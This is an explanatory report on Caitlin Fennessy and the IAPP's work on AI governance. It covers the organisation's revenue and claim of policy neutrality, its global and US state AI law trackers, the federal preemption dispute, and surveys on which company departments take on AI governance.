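# Caitlin Fennessy and the IAPP's research on AI governance and legislation

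## Fennessy's career and her role at the IAPP

Caitlin Fennessy is vice president and chief knowledge officer of the IAPP, the International Association of Privacy Professionals. The IAPP is a non-profit membership body for people whose job is to make organisations comply with privacy law and, since 2023, for people who do similar work on artificial intelligence. Fennessy guides its research and publishing strategy. According to its *About* page, the IAPP includes more than 100,000 professionals and has members in 155 countries. Her post carries some weight in AI law because many of the people who read the IAPP's work are lawyers and compliance officers who have to put new statutes into practice at their employers. The IAPP supplies them with lists of AI laws and bills, surveys of how other companies organise this work, daily news, courses and an exam.

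She came to AI from a fairly specialised corner of privacy law, the rules for moving personal data between countries.

### Government work and Privacy Shield

Fennessy has a bachelor's degree in social policy from Northwestern University and a master's in public affairs from Princeton. The first jobs listed in her biography on Lawfare's *Caitlin Fennessy* page, both undated, are with the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and in the National Security Division of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that prepares the president's budget.

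Fennessy joined the International Trade Administration, part of the US Department of Commerce, in 2009 and stayed ten years. She was a senior policy adviser on its data flows and privacy team. She was also a delegate to and vice chair of the data privacy subgroup of APEC, the forum of Pacific Rim economies. There, according to the IAPP notice of her hiring, she worked on implementing APEC's cross-border privacy rules and aligning them with the European Union's data transfer mechanisms. While at the agency, she taught international privacy law at the University of New Hampshire in 2014 and the University of Maine in 2015 and 2016. Her last government post was director of the EU-US Privacy Shield.

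Privacy Shield was a legal route for sending Europeans' personal data to American companies. EU law restricts such transfers when the European Commission has not found the receiving country's protections adequate. For the United States, the workaround has been a scheme that companies join individually. The EU's Court of Justice invalidated the first, Safe Harbor, in 2015. Fennessy's agency had administered Safe Harbor and then negotiated Privacy Shield with the Commission to replace it. Companies joined voluntarily by certifying to the Department of Commerce, and again every year, that they followed the scheme's privacy principles. The Federal Trade Commission could act against companies that broke this public promise. In July 2020, the court struck down Privacy Shield too, in *Schrems II*. It held that US surveillance law gave agencies too much access to Europeans' data and gave Europeans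 no effective way to seek redress. The EU-US Data Privacy Framework replaced Privacy Shield in 2023.

Fennessy had left government more than a year before that ruling, and explaining its consequences became a large part of her work at the IAPP. The IAPP's *Caitlin Fennessy, CIPP/US* page lists her talks and articles up to 2025, many of them on *Schrems II*, standard contract clauses and the successor framework. Three have AI in the title, the earliest being a talk from 2021.

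### From senior fellow to chief knowledge officer

The IAPP hired Fennessy in 2019 as a senior privacy fellow, a new role starting in early March. She was to build practical tools for privacy offices and explain the many government and industry frameworks that might affect them. She already held an IAPP certification and had spoken at its events more than a dozen times. In the IAPP's news report on her later promotion, *Caitlin Fennessy to lead as IAPP VP, chief knowledge officer*, Bryant writes that Fennessy joined as research director. She probably changed titles soon after arriving, and the report left out the first one. As research director, she also led the IAPP's privacy engineering initiative, according to ISC2's speaker page, *Caitlin Fennessy CIPP(US)*.

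On 4 October 2021 the IAPP (2021) announced Fennessy's appointment as vice president and chief knowledge officer. She succeeded Omer Tene, who was leaving for the law firm Goodwin after eight years. According to the announcement, she would set the strategic direction for research, publications, communications and programming. Later biographies add external affairs. Fennessy told Bryant that she loved the field partly because "it has never stopped changing".

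She still holds the post. The IAPP leadership page lists her under the same title. The page is undated but must be fairly recent, because it shows the board that the IAPP (2026) announced on 3 February 2026 and already lists a different employer for one of the new directors, Stephan Geering, than the announcement did.

Fennessy's appointments outside the IAPP have mostly concerned data transfers. RSA Conference's *Caitlin Fennessy* page lists her as an inaugural member of the UK's International Data Transfers Expert Council and a member of a German Marshall task force on trusted data sharing. She also sits on the advisory board of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

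### What the IAPP is and how it earns its money

The IAPP was founded in 2000 and is based in Portsmouth, New Hampshire. For tax purposes it is a business league, the same category as a chamber of commerce, and donations to it are not deductible. ProPublica's *International Association Of Privacy Professionals*, a collection of the IAPP's tax filings, shows revenue of $71.3 million in 2024, about six times the figure for 2013. The IAPP received no contributions that year, and 89% of its revenue came from services it sells.

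The filing for 2022, IAPP's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, breaks those services down:

| Source of revenue, 2022 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Training and certification | $18.9 million |
| Events | $18.7 million |
| Membership dues | $12.9 million |
| Advertising and publications | $3.1 million |

Training, exams and events made up nearly two thirds of that year's $58.3 million in revenue. Research has no separate income line. It is part of what members get for their dues, and it presumably also helps attract people to the courses and conferences.

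This business grows when legislatures pass laws. The clearest example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. In a background sheet from about that year, the IAPP said its membership had grown 45% in each of two consecutive years, and credited the GDPR and the rise of privacy as a political issue. It also reported selling more than 18,000 exams in one year, with the European version of its main certificate the most sought after. Tax filings show that revenue from services rose by about half, from $27.6 million in 2017 to $41.3 million in 2018. Readers should know that the IAPP both publishes research on how much new law is coming and sells the training for it, though this doesn't show that the research is slanted.

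### The move into AI

AI governance means the policies, processes and staff an organisation has for controlling the risks of the AI it builds or uses, and the laws that require this. In 2023 few organisations had staff for it, and the IAPP set out to supply them. On 10 May the IAPP (2023) launched an AI Governance Center, with plans for a newsletter, an annual conference, training and a certificate.

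The IAPP argued that privacy departments were already taking on AI governance work. J. Trevor Hughes, its chief executive, cited a survey by the IAPP and the consultancy FTI, in which over half of the respondents designing an approach to AI governance were building it on top of a privacy programme. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft, Google Join AI Advisory Board to Prep Oversight Teams* (2023) gives impact assessments as an example of the overlap. Privacy staff use them before a product launch to work out how the product would affect the personal data a company holds. A similar assessment can be used to check whether an automated lending decision would discriminate.

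In Tech Brew's *Big Tech execs to advise on ‘upskilling’ for AI governance* (2023), Hughes acknowledged that privacy staff would have to learn about algorithmic bias, fairness and discriminatory outcomes, which fall outside their traditional work. That gap in their knowledge is also a market for the IAPP. "We're going to stay in our lane," he said, and then promised to professionalise the new field as fast as possible.

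The products followed within a year. Online training began in October 2023, and the headline of IAPP's *45 Global Organizations Commit to Training AI Governance Professionals* (2023) gives an idea of the early demand. Some of the Center's "foundational supporters" also had products to sell. OneTrust's *Preparing organizations for the next trust frontier* (2023) announced the software vendor's support for the Center and promoted its AI governance products in the same release. In March 2024 the IAPP (2024) launched the exam for its Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional certificate, at $649 for members and $799 for nonmembers. More than 4,000 people had already signed up for the training.

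On 23 September 2024 the IAPP (2024) widened its mission from the privacy profession to "privacy, AI governance and digital responsibility", opened a Cybersecurity Law Center and replaced its full name with the four letters, though tax records and journalists still use the old name. "Privacy" was the sole descriptor in the title of its flagship conference until 2026, according to MLex's *IAPP Global Summit 2026* page. The IAPP billed that year's event, held in Washington from 31 March to 2 April, as "Privacy | AI governance | Cybersecurity law". The IAPP also has a Legal AI Initiative, on AI in the practice of law, and its *AI in Legal Services Advisory Board* page lists advisers to the initiative from law firms and technology companies.

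This work often refers to the EU AI Act and to federal preemption. The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, sets duties according to a system's risk and takes effect in stages. Systems for certain listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, count as high-risk and must meet extra requirements. Federal preemption is the American constitutional doctrine by which federal law displaces state law. It matters for AI because a federal statute could override some or all of the many AI rules that states have been passing. Zweifel-Keegan mentions California's law on the most advanced models and similar laws in New York and Illinois in *A view from DC*.

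### Who does what

A chief knowledge officer's name rarely appears on a report. Fennessy sets direction across several departments, and Joe Jones, the research and insights director, heads research under her. His speaker biography, DeusM's *Joe Jones*, describes him as leading the team, giving it strategic direction and contributing to the content himself. Both job descriptions include strategy, so an outsider cannot tell from the titles which of the two decided to undertake a given study.

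The IAPP's page of in-house experts lists several of the people who do the research. Müge Fazlioglu is principal researcher for privacy law and policy, Saz Kanthasamy is principal researcher for privacy management, and Brandon LaLonde is an analyst. Jim Dempsey runs the Cybersecurity Law Center, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan heads the Washington office, and Isabelle Roccia heads the European office.

Fennessy's key colleague on AI is Ashley Casovan, managing director of the AI Governance Center since October 2023. Casovan previously worked at the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit, and before that for the Canadian government, where she led the development of a national policy on responsible AI. When the IAPP (2023) announced her appointment, it gave her the role of "primary thought leader and public voice for the IAPP on AI governance". This partly explains why Fennessy, though senior in the organisation,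 is not the person the IAPP usually puts forward on AI. Bracy, in *What makes an AI governance professional*, credits Casovan with helping to shape the IAPP's training and certification, and with work on a textbook, the AI conferences and a framework of the skills AI governance professionals need.

The Center's advisory board, which draws on people from outside the IAPP, also helped write the list of knowledge that the exam tests, according to the IAPP's candidate handbook (2024). The current advisory board includes staff of OpenAI, Cohere, Adobe and Oracle, academics from Oxford and Brown, and a Singaporean regulator, according to the IAPP's *AI governance* page. The IAPP's main board of directors also has members from Google, Apple and OpenAI. Companies that AI laws regulate therefore have people helping to govern a body that explains those laws, though judging by the published lists, they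 share the advisory board with several people who have no such stake.

### "Policy neutral"

The IAPP describes itself as policy neutral. It explained this most fully in the background sheet of about 2018, where it promised not to advocate or lobby for any position on privacy issues. It called itself a "big tent" that gives a platform to all its members, from start-ups and advertising firms to campaign groups and regulators. US tax law would allow a business league to lobby, but the IAPP left the line for lobbying fees blank in the 2022 return. This is consistent with its claim, although the line covers only payments to outside lobbyists.

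IAPP staff publish their own opinions despite the organization's neutrality. Zweifel-Keegan's column of 4 December 2026, on proposals to regulate the speed of AI development, carries an opinion label and an editor's note that the IAPP is policy neutral and publishes such pieces so that members hear a range of views. Fennessy directs the strategy for publications, but a column like that is evidence only of Zweifel-Keegan's views.

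The policy also affects how to read Fennessy's own remarks. When she calls a law complicated or expects companies to struggle with it, she is most naturally read as describing the law for people who have to comply, not calling for its repeal. Her silence on whether a bill should pass also reveals little, since her employer's policy gives her a reason to keep quiet whatever she privately believes. She is presumably one of the people who have to protect that policy, because her remit includes communications and external affairs.

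The IAPP states one exception to its neutrality. It takes no position "beyond its mission to define, support and improve the privacy profession", and that mission now also covers AI governance. The IAPP firmly believes that organisations need trained people to govern AI, and it has a good deal of revenue at stake. If Fennessy said the same, she would very likely be sincere, but she would also be stating the IAPP's position.

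## Tracking AI laws worldwide and in the US states

The IAPP publishes two AI legislation trackers, one for countries and one for US states. Both are regularly revised tables of laws, bills and policies. Fennessy is not listed as a contributor to either.

### The global tracker

The January 2026 edition of the IAPP's *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker* covers 29 jurisdictions on six continents. The EU counts as one jurisdiction, and its member states have no separate entries. The four contributors, who include Simpson and Denney, are a lawyer at Crowell & Moring, a former summer intern, a research fellow and the IAPP's Müge Fazlioglu. The IAPP asks readers to email anything the tracker has missed.

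Each entry has four columns: AI laws and policies, the relevant authorities, other laws that bear on AI, and "wider AI context". The IAPP calls its list a subset and doesn't claim to include every initiative, even in the countries it covers. It warns that its map shows only which places have entries, not how active they are. It dates the edition but gives no timetable for revisions.

Japan's entry is typical. The first column starts with a 2022 national strategy and "agile governance", under which the government issues non-binding guidance and leaves companies largely to regulate themselves. It then lists the AI Promotion Act of May 2025. According to the tracker, the act requires companies to cooperate with government safety measures and lets the government name a company whose use of AI violates human rights. The rest of the column lists non-binding documents, such as white papers, draft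 guidelines and two guides to testing AI models for safety. The second column lists five authorities, and the third lists six laws in force, covering areas such as personal information, product liability and copyright. The fourth lists Japan's international commitments and a minister's statement that copyright can't be enforced on material used to train AI.

A compliance officer could use the tracker as a reading list, but hardly as legal advice. William Simpson writes in his article on the same update that the Japanese act encourages companies to cooperate, while the tracker lists cooperation as a requirement. A company would first want to know whether it has a duty to cooperate, and it would have to read the act to find out.

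According to the tracker's introduction, governments often, if not always, begin with a strategy or an ethics policy and legislate later. In *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker: Highlights and takeaways* (February 2026), Simpson treats the EU AI Act as the peak of comprehensive AI legislation and sees a more recent trend towards lighter limits, for the sake of competition and innovation. At the time, the EU was considering pausing part of the act.

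Several entries support this: as of January, the UK had delayed its plans to regulate, New Zealand had promised a "light-touch" approach, and Australia's Productivity Commission had warned against over-regulation. South Korea's entry fits less well, because its AI Framework Act of January 2025 strengthens safety and transparency requirements, though it also supports research and AI adoption. Nor do the entries for China, which now generally makes service providers label AI-generated content, and Argentina, whose congress has debated a bill in the spirit of the EU's, fit so well. The tracker has no score for how strict a country's rules are, so the turn towards lighter regulation is Simpson's judgement from the entries. That judgement seems reasonable for the richer democracies but weaker for the world as a whole.

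### The state tracker

The IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) has tighter rules, including a bill only if it explicitly applies to private organisations and isn't confined to one sector. It leaves out bills about government's own use of AI, bills that only create a task force, and sectoral laws such as New York City's on automated hiring tools. On the tracker's web page, *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker* (2024), the IAPP explains that government-only rules generally put no immediate obligation on companies, and that sectoral ones are significant but limited in scope. As a result, an Illinois law on AI in employment appears in the global tracker's American entry but not in the state tracker.

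Each row has a letter for the kind of AI covered. A stands for all systems, F for foundation or frontier models (the large general-purpose ones), D for automated decision-making and G for generative AI. Twelve columns follow for types of duty:

- a governance programme with documentation, assessments, staff training, and a named responsible person
- general notice, labelling, explanations or incident reports, and documents that developers pass on to their customers
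- registration with a government body, and third-party review
- a right to opt out or appeal, and nondiscrimination

A digit in a column shows whether the duty falls on organisations that deploy AI (1), developers (2) or distributors (3). Other columns track the bill through six stages, from introduction to the governor's signature.

The 3 March 2026 edition of the chart lists eight signed laws in five states: three in California, two in Utah, and one each in Colorado, New York and Texas. It also lists 55 active entries from 22 states and two inactive ones. Illinois and New York account for 20 of the active entries. These totals come from counting the rows, since the chart doesn't print any. The number of bills is slightly higher because some entries pair a House bill with the matching Senate bill.

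California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has an F and three 2s, so it binds only developers, and only for their most powerful models. Judging by the description in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the 2s appear to stand for governance documents, public notice and incident reporting. The row doesn't show that the law's reporting duties concern catastrophes, such as the creation of weapons of mass destruction, or a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage.

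Two Illinois bills, SB 3312 and HB 4799, would exempt what the attorney general learns about safety incidents from public records requests. The IAPP cautions on its web page that a check mark "does not imply identical obligations".

Sentinella and Zweifel-Keegan acknowledge two more limits in the IAPP's *US state AI legislation*, a review of the 2025 session. The tracker codes voluntary measures the same way as mandatory ones, although many bills don't require a risk programme and only offer some liability protection to companies that adopt one. When a bill has separate rules for generative AI and automated decisions, the chart doesn't show which duties apply to which technology.

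### Eight laws and a thousand bills

In December 2025 TechNet, a network of technology executives, welcomed an executive order against state AI laws. TechNet said that states had introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills that year, "creating a maze of conflicting and unworkable requirements". The figure is supported by the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which tracked 1,033 such bills in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 SUPPLEMENTAL* (2025).

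The Future of Privacy Forum, the think tank on whose advisory board Fennessy sits, also counts AI bills and laws. Its counts fall between the IAPP's and the NCSL's because it includes anything that could directly or indirectly affect private-sector AI. *The State of State AI* gives its bill count, and *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) lists the enacted laws.

| Who counted | What they counted | Number |
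|---|---|---|
| IAPP | Signed cross-sector laws for private organisations, March 2026 | 8 |
| IAPP | Active entries under the same rules, March 2026 | 55 |
| Future of Privacy Forum | State laws enacted 2023–2025 that affect private-sector AI | 27 |
| Future of Privacy Forum | Bills in 2025 that could affect private-sector AI | 210 |
| NCSL, in Botero and Zweifel-Keegan | Private-sector AI bills in 2025 | 589 |
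| NCSL, in Future of Privacy Forum | All AI-related bills in 2025 | 1,033 |

The number rises more than a hundredfold from top to bottom because the counts measure different things. "Private sector" can also mean different things. In the Forum's breakdown of the 1,033 bills, only 10.5% are in the private-sector use category, which is about 108 bills, far fewer than 589. The larger figure presumably includes bills filed under health, education or other headings that also affect companies.

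TechNet's number supports the claim that state legislators are intensely interested in AI and that following all their bills is a lot of work, but it doesn't justify the word "requirements". A bill requires nothing until it passes, and of the Forum's 210 bills in 2025, only 20 were enacted or had cleared the legislature. The 1,033 also include spending bills, studies and rules for government's own use of AI.

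The IAPP's list of eight laws includes only broad AI laws that a company in almost any industry might have to follow, so it understates the total burden. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan found more than 60 bills in 30 states that focus on chatbots, about as many as the tracker's whole active list. A hospital or an insurer that relied on the chart alone would miss much of what applies to it.

### The preemption dispute

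How many of these laws survive depends partly on whether the federal government preempts them. According to Duball's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*, a House committee added a moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to a large budget bill in May 2025, and the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. A second attempt in Congress, through the annual defence bill, failed after opposition from both parties, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

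President Trump then acted without Congress. In an order of 11 December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to fight state AI laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. Moore & Van Allen's *President Trump Takes Aim at State Artificial Intelligence Regulation with Limited Exceptions* lists the order's few exceptions, which include child safety, data centres and state governments' own use of AI. A leaked draft had included the same figure as TechNet in a complaint about "over 1,000 AI bills".

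An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so on 20 March 2026 the administration turned to Congress with the White House's *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its central request is that Congress preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", as quoted in the R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal law already overrides a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

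The main bill comes from two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes their first draft, which appeared in June. Their later FRONTIER Act is narrow. It would stop states from putting new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. States would keep their rules for organisations that use AI and their protections for minors.

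According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), Trahan called in November for "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one. At the end of the month, none of the administration's moves was a statute, and Democrats were due to take control of the House in January.

Federal pressure may still have had an effect. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) finds that this year's new state laws moved towards child safety, data centres and consumer protection. The December order had exempted the first two.

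Supporters of one national standard argue mostly that state laws are inconsistent. Engine, a start-up advocacy group, argues in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that a company with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations. R Street also cites competition with China. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that a ten-year pause on state rules would save the federal government $600 billion (S&P Global, 2025). That estimate is for a pause, not for a national standard, which would have its own compliance costs.

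Opponents reply that state laws are converging without federal intervention, so the biggest developers face mostly the same rules in several states. New York's governor signed the state's frontier-model law on condition that the legislature amend it to nearly match California's, and a Massachusetts bill reproduces the Californian text.

Engine's complaint is more convincing for the narrow rules on chatbots, pricing or health, which differ a good deal from state to state. But the FRONTIER Act, the bill with the best prospects, would leave most of those rules in place and standardise the area where state laws already look most alike.

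Supporters of state AI laws argue that Congress has produced nothing to replace them. Senator Jack Reed, a Democrat, told Semafor that states must lead because Washington had not yet come up with appropriate legislation. The Republican governors of Florida and Arkansas also opposed preemption, citing the states' role in protecting consumers where no federal rules exist. The Institute for Law & AI similarly argues that the 2025 moratorium would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing".

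In the leaked draft, the administration answered that some state laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce between states. Danielle Davis of the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies objected that the Justice Department normally defends a standard Congress has set, but would here be using litigation to create one. The Institute's middle position seems about right. It opposed an Obernolte–Trahan bill as written, but would welcome a similar one with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

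### AI policy without an AI law

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what technology may leave the country, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. An executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement for AI models, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the government now has one in practice.

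A business that had built a product on either model would have lost it for almost three weeks. Few of the duties in the state tracker could disrupt a customer that much, but neither tracker has an obvious place for the event because it involved no state, bill or new statute. The global tracker lists export controls on AI chips under "wider AI context", its column for background, and an order against a single company would probably go there too. However, the IAPP could put it in the main column, where it lists executive orders.

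The FRONTIER Act would write at least one such power into law. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the government could order restrictions on a frontier model, the developer could demand a hearing, and a federal court could review the result. Penalties would reach $10 million per violation per day. This process would be the only way for a federal body to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether that clause would have blocked the June action, because the government could have cited another reason, such as export policy, and argued that the clause didn't apply.

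### Enforcement and delay

Trackers are useful for seeing which laws exist, roughly what they require and which ideas are spreading. In March, for instance, 13 of the 55 active entries covered frontier models, though only two states had signed such laws. Trackers are much less useful for seeing whether a law has any practical effect. The last stage in the state chart is "signed". The web page adds effective dates, but there is no column for lawsuits, investigations or fines.

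In the March edition, Colorado's AI Act has marks in eight of the twelve columns, more than any other signed law. The web page of October 2025 had given its effective date as 1 February 2026, but in January the global tracker noted a delay. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the law. On 27 April a federal court put enforcement on hold, as Kelley Drye's *AI Regulatory Roundup* (2026) reports, and on 14 May the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. Anyone still using the March chart in June would have prepared for duties that the state had rewritten in May.

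Other changes came soon after. Connecticut's governor signed an AI law on 29 May, according to the law firm Wiley's *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law* (2026). Illinois legislators passed a frontier-model bill with the first requirement for yearly outside audits. Duball and White's *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line* (2026), by the IAPP's own journalists, covered the Illinois bill while it awaited enactment, so members who read the news as well as the chart would have known about it.

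The global tracker goes out of date in a different way, apparently because its editors add new material more readily than they remove old material. The UK entry lists the AI Security Institute among the authorities, then refers readers to the "AI Safety Institute", the same body's former name. The American entry reports Trump's orders to remove barriers to AI and block state laws, but three columns over it still describes the American approach as a slow and incremental effort to preserve civil and human rights.

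## Surveys and case studies of who does AI governance

Since 2023 the IAPP has argued that the person at each company who has to read the new AI laws and get the company to follow them will often come from the privacy department. The strongest form of the claim is that privacy professionals are becoming AI governance professionals.

Fennessy spoke on a related subject in Switzerland in October 2024, in a talk the IAPP lists as "The Evolving Role of Privacy Leaders in Digital Governance". Digital governance is the IAPP's term for managing privacy, AI, cybersecurity and related duties together. The title suggests she thought the role was changing, but no text of the talk appears to be public, and no published statement of the claim in her own words has come to light. The versions below come from the IAPP and her colleagues.

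### From programmes to people

The claim has grown over time. The FTI survey that Hughes cited in 2023 showed only that many AI governance programmes were being built on privacy programmes, not who would run them.

In the IAPP's 2024 report on digital governance, 69% of the chief privacy officers surveyed had gained AI duties. These officers head privacy departments and are probably the first people a chief executive would call about a new kind of data problem, so the figure is weak evidence about the staff under them. By April 2025 the IAPP was making the broader claim that "a strong number" of privacy professionals were "continually asked to take on AI governance roles", but it gave no figure.

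That sentence comes from the IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), which provides the most detailed evidence on the question. The IAPP produced it with Credo AI, a company that sells AI governance software. Fennessy is not among the five people it lists as contacts. The report combines case studies from seven companies with the IAPP's annual governance survey, which more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories answered in spring 2024. The 69% may well come from the same survey; if so, the two reports are not independent evidence.

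The 2025 report is about who AI governance professionals are, but its page headers wrongly call it the "AI Governance in Practice Report", the name of a 2024 guide. That guide goes through the stages of an AI system's life and recommends controls. Casovan, Jones and Chaudhry write in *At-a-Glance* that it is meant to tell AI governance professionals about the most significant challenges in building a programme.

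### What the 2025 report found

Of the organisations surveyed, 77% were working on AI governance. The share was close to 90% among those already using AI and 30% among those not using it. The IAPP suggests that the 30% may be putting rules in place before they start using AI.

The question was easy to say yes to, since a company could presumably have done so with a written policy but no dedicated employees. The IAPP notes from its case studies that companies are often in this position until they decide to rely on AI more heavily. The numbers were lower on stricter measures, as only 39% had a committee that dealt with AI governance, and 18% thought their budget for it was sufficient, while 64% didn't.

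The IAPP also reports that 47% of respondents ranked AI governance among their organisation's top five strategic priorities. However, one of its tables lists the same 47% under strategic *privacy* priorities. If the IAPP worded the question that way, the figure reflects the priorities of privacy departments, which might be quite different from a chief executive's.

Although the sample covered 45 countries, North American organisations made up 65% of it and European ones 24%. About 71% of respondents worked for organisations with at least 1,000 employees. The results are best read as describing large Western employers, most of which probably already had privacy staff.

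The two most common obstacles to AI governance, each chosen by 49% of respondents, were a poor understanding of AI and a poor understanding of the organisation's compliance obligations. Unclear expectations for AI came next at 39%, then too few resources at 37%. Only 10% cited a lack of board support. Most respondents (61%) said they had no tangible metrics for reporting on their work to superiors, which makes it harder for a company to tell whether its governance is reducing risk.

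### How short of staff are they?

The report gives two figures for the shortage of qualified AI professionals. The figure is 23.5% in the executive summary and in the IAPP's one-page version of the report, but 31% in the chart of obstacles. The IAPP doesn't explain the difference.

The most likely explanation is that the percentages have different bases. If 158 of the 671 respondents chose this obstacle, they would be 23.5% of the full sample and about 31% of the roughly 517 respondents whose organisations were working on AI governance. If this explanation is right, the other percentages in the chart also leave out respondents whose organisations were doing no AI governance, and would be lower for the full sample.

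According to the summary page, 98% of organisations expected to need additional employees for AI governance, but only 8% were recruiting for it. This appears to be strong evidence for the claim about privacy professionals, because if nearly every organisation needs people and few are hiring, existing staff must be doing the work.

But the 98% is doubtful. The tables behind it count the "people needed for AI governance in the next year", with an average of 9.8. A company with a team of five that expected to keep a team of five could have answered "1-10" and been counted as needing more staff. The IAPP writes elsewhere in the report that it saw no sign of these teams growing significantly in 2025. The 8% is more reliable, and it suggests that companies were mostly reassigning people they already had.

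### Which department gets the work

The IAPP asked which department had primary responsibility for AI governance and which others would have additional involvement. The second count excludes the lead department, so adding a department's two figures gives the approximate share of organisations in which it leads or shares in the work.

| Department | Leads AI governance | Adds AI governance work | Sum |
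|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 22% | 57% | 79% |
| Legal and compliance | 22% | 55% | 77% |
| IT | 17% | 52% | 69% |
| Security | 5% | 53% | 58% |
| Data governance | 10% | 44% | 54% |
| Ethics and compliance | 6% | 35% | 41% |

The table suggests that AI governance is extra work for several departments, and that privacy is usually one of them. Privacy ranks first at 57%, but company lawyers are close behind and IT staff a little further back, so the figure doesn't show that privacy professionals in particular are becoming AI governance professionals.

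The middle column is also partly a forecast. The full report describes departments that "will have" additional involvement, while the IAPP's summary uses "have or will have". That 57% could reflect both a privacy officer who had spent a year assessing AI systems and one who only expected to be asked. Even someone who has taken on AI duties may still spend most of the week on privacy.

### Mastercard

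The case studies show better than the survey how privacy staff come to work on AI governance. At Mastercard, it started when the privacy and data strategy teams worked together to comply with the GDPR. They decided early on that the company also needed a framework for AI. In 2022, after almost five years of close cooperation, Mastercard brought them together in a central AI governance programme.

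The core team has lawyers, compliance officers, policy experts and data scientists. It screens AI projects from every department and concentrates on the riskier ones, which use personal information or could affect people, society or the company's reputation. It then calls in whatever expertise the project needs, such as an intellectual property lawyer if a system might infringe intellectual property. Potentially high-risk projects go to an AI and Data Council of senior leaders, and the team and the council tell the department what it must do to reduce the risk.

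Mastercard's chief privacy officer co-chairs the council with the chief AI and data officer. Mastercard is probably about as strong an example for the IAPP's claim as any real company, yet even there the privacy office shares control. The company has also had to hire people with new skills or train existing staff.

IBM similarly put its Chief Privacy Office, later renamed the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology, in charge of responsible AI. It adapted a system first built for privacy assessments and GDPR compliance. At Randstad, a recruitment company, the legal and data protection department noticed the legal implications of advanced AI in 2018 and brought in IT. The programme moved further from IT towards privacy and compliance after a chief technology officer left. The choice of department can therefore depend on who raised the problem first or on staff changes.

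Cohere, which develops AI models, is a counterexample. Its Responsible Machine Learning team combines specialists in model safety, security and data with legal, policy and product staff, and the case study doesn't describe a privacy office in a leading role. A company that builds models has to test and change them, and a privacy background helps less with that. The companies supplied the accounts, so they probably include few failures.

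### How far to trust the evidence

The IAPP also argues that privacy departments, along with ethics and compliance departments, are probably the better choice to lead AI governance. Where privacy led, 67% of respondents were confident that their organisation could comply with the EU AI Act, compared with 52% overall and 36% where IT led. Confidence was highest, at 74%, where ethics and compliance led.

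This is weak evidence for such advice. None of the act's duties applied yet in spring 2024, so respondents were predicting how they would cope with them. Many respondents in privacy-led organisations probably worked in the privacy department and were in effect rating themselves. Company size might also explain part of the result. Organisations that gave the job to ethics and compliance had 43,460 employees on average, compared with 24,565 for the whole sample, and the IAPP finds that confidence rises with size.

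The report doesn't describe how the IAPP recruited its respondents, but presumably most came through its membership and contacts. Companies with no privacy staff would rarely appear in such a survey, and they have nobody from privacy who could take on AI governance. The 57% is therefore probably too high for companies in general.

The IAPP also has a commercial interest. The report includes a promotional quotation from an executive at HCLTech, a technology company, who says that the IAPP's AI governance certificate "stands out when recruiting new staff".

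Still, the IAPP doesn't seem to have arranged the data to sell courses. It published the finding that only 13% of respondents named a lack of professional training or certification as an obstacle, one of the lowest figures in the chart. The IAPP could fairly argue, though, that training would help the 49% who said their organisations didn't understand AI. Respondents also don't seem to have exaggerated their own importance much, since only 22% said the privacy department was in charge. The bigger weakness now is that the answers are more than two and a half years old and describe companies that were just starting on AI governance.

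### Smaller privacy teams

A survey by another association suggests less promising career prospects. ISACA (2026), whose members work in fields such as information security, audit and risk, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals and found that the median privacy team had shrunk from eight people to five in a year. ISACA's *Exploring the State of Privacy in 2025* (2025) had reported a drop from nine to eight the year before. The responses to the 2026 survey date from September 2025, according to IDM's *Budget Cuts Hit Privacy Teams Hard* (2026), so they are well over a year more recent than the IAPP's.

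Half of ISACA's respondents expected their privacy budget to fall in the next 12 months, and 65% found their job more stressful than five years earlier. The most common source of stress, cited by 71%, was the rapid evolution of technology.

The fall in median privacy team size doesn't contradict the finding that privacy staff are getting AI work. Some companies may have moved people from privacy into new AI teams. Budget cuts could also explain the fall, as could a change in who answered the survey. ISACA's figures can't show which explanation is right, but they make it harder to treat new AI duties as a sign that privacy departments are thriving. A team of five that takes on AI reviews has to drop other work or do everything less thoroughly.

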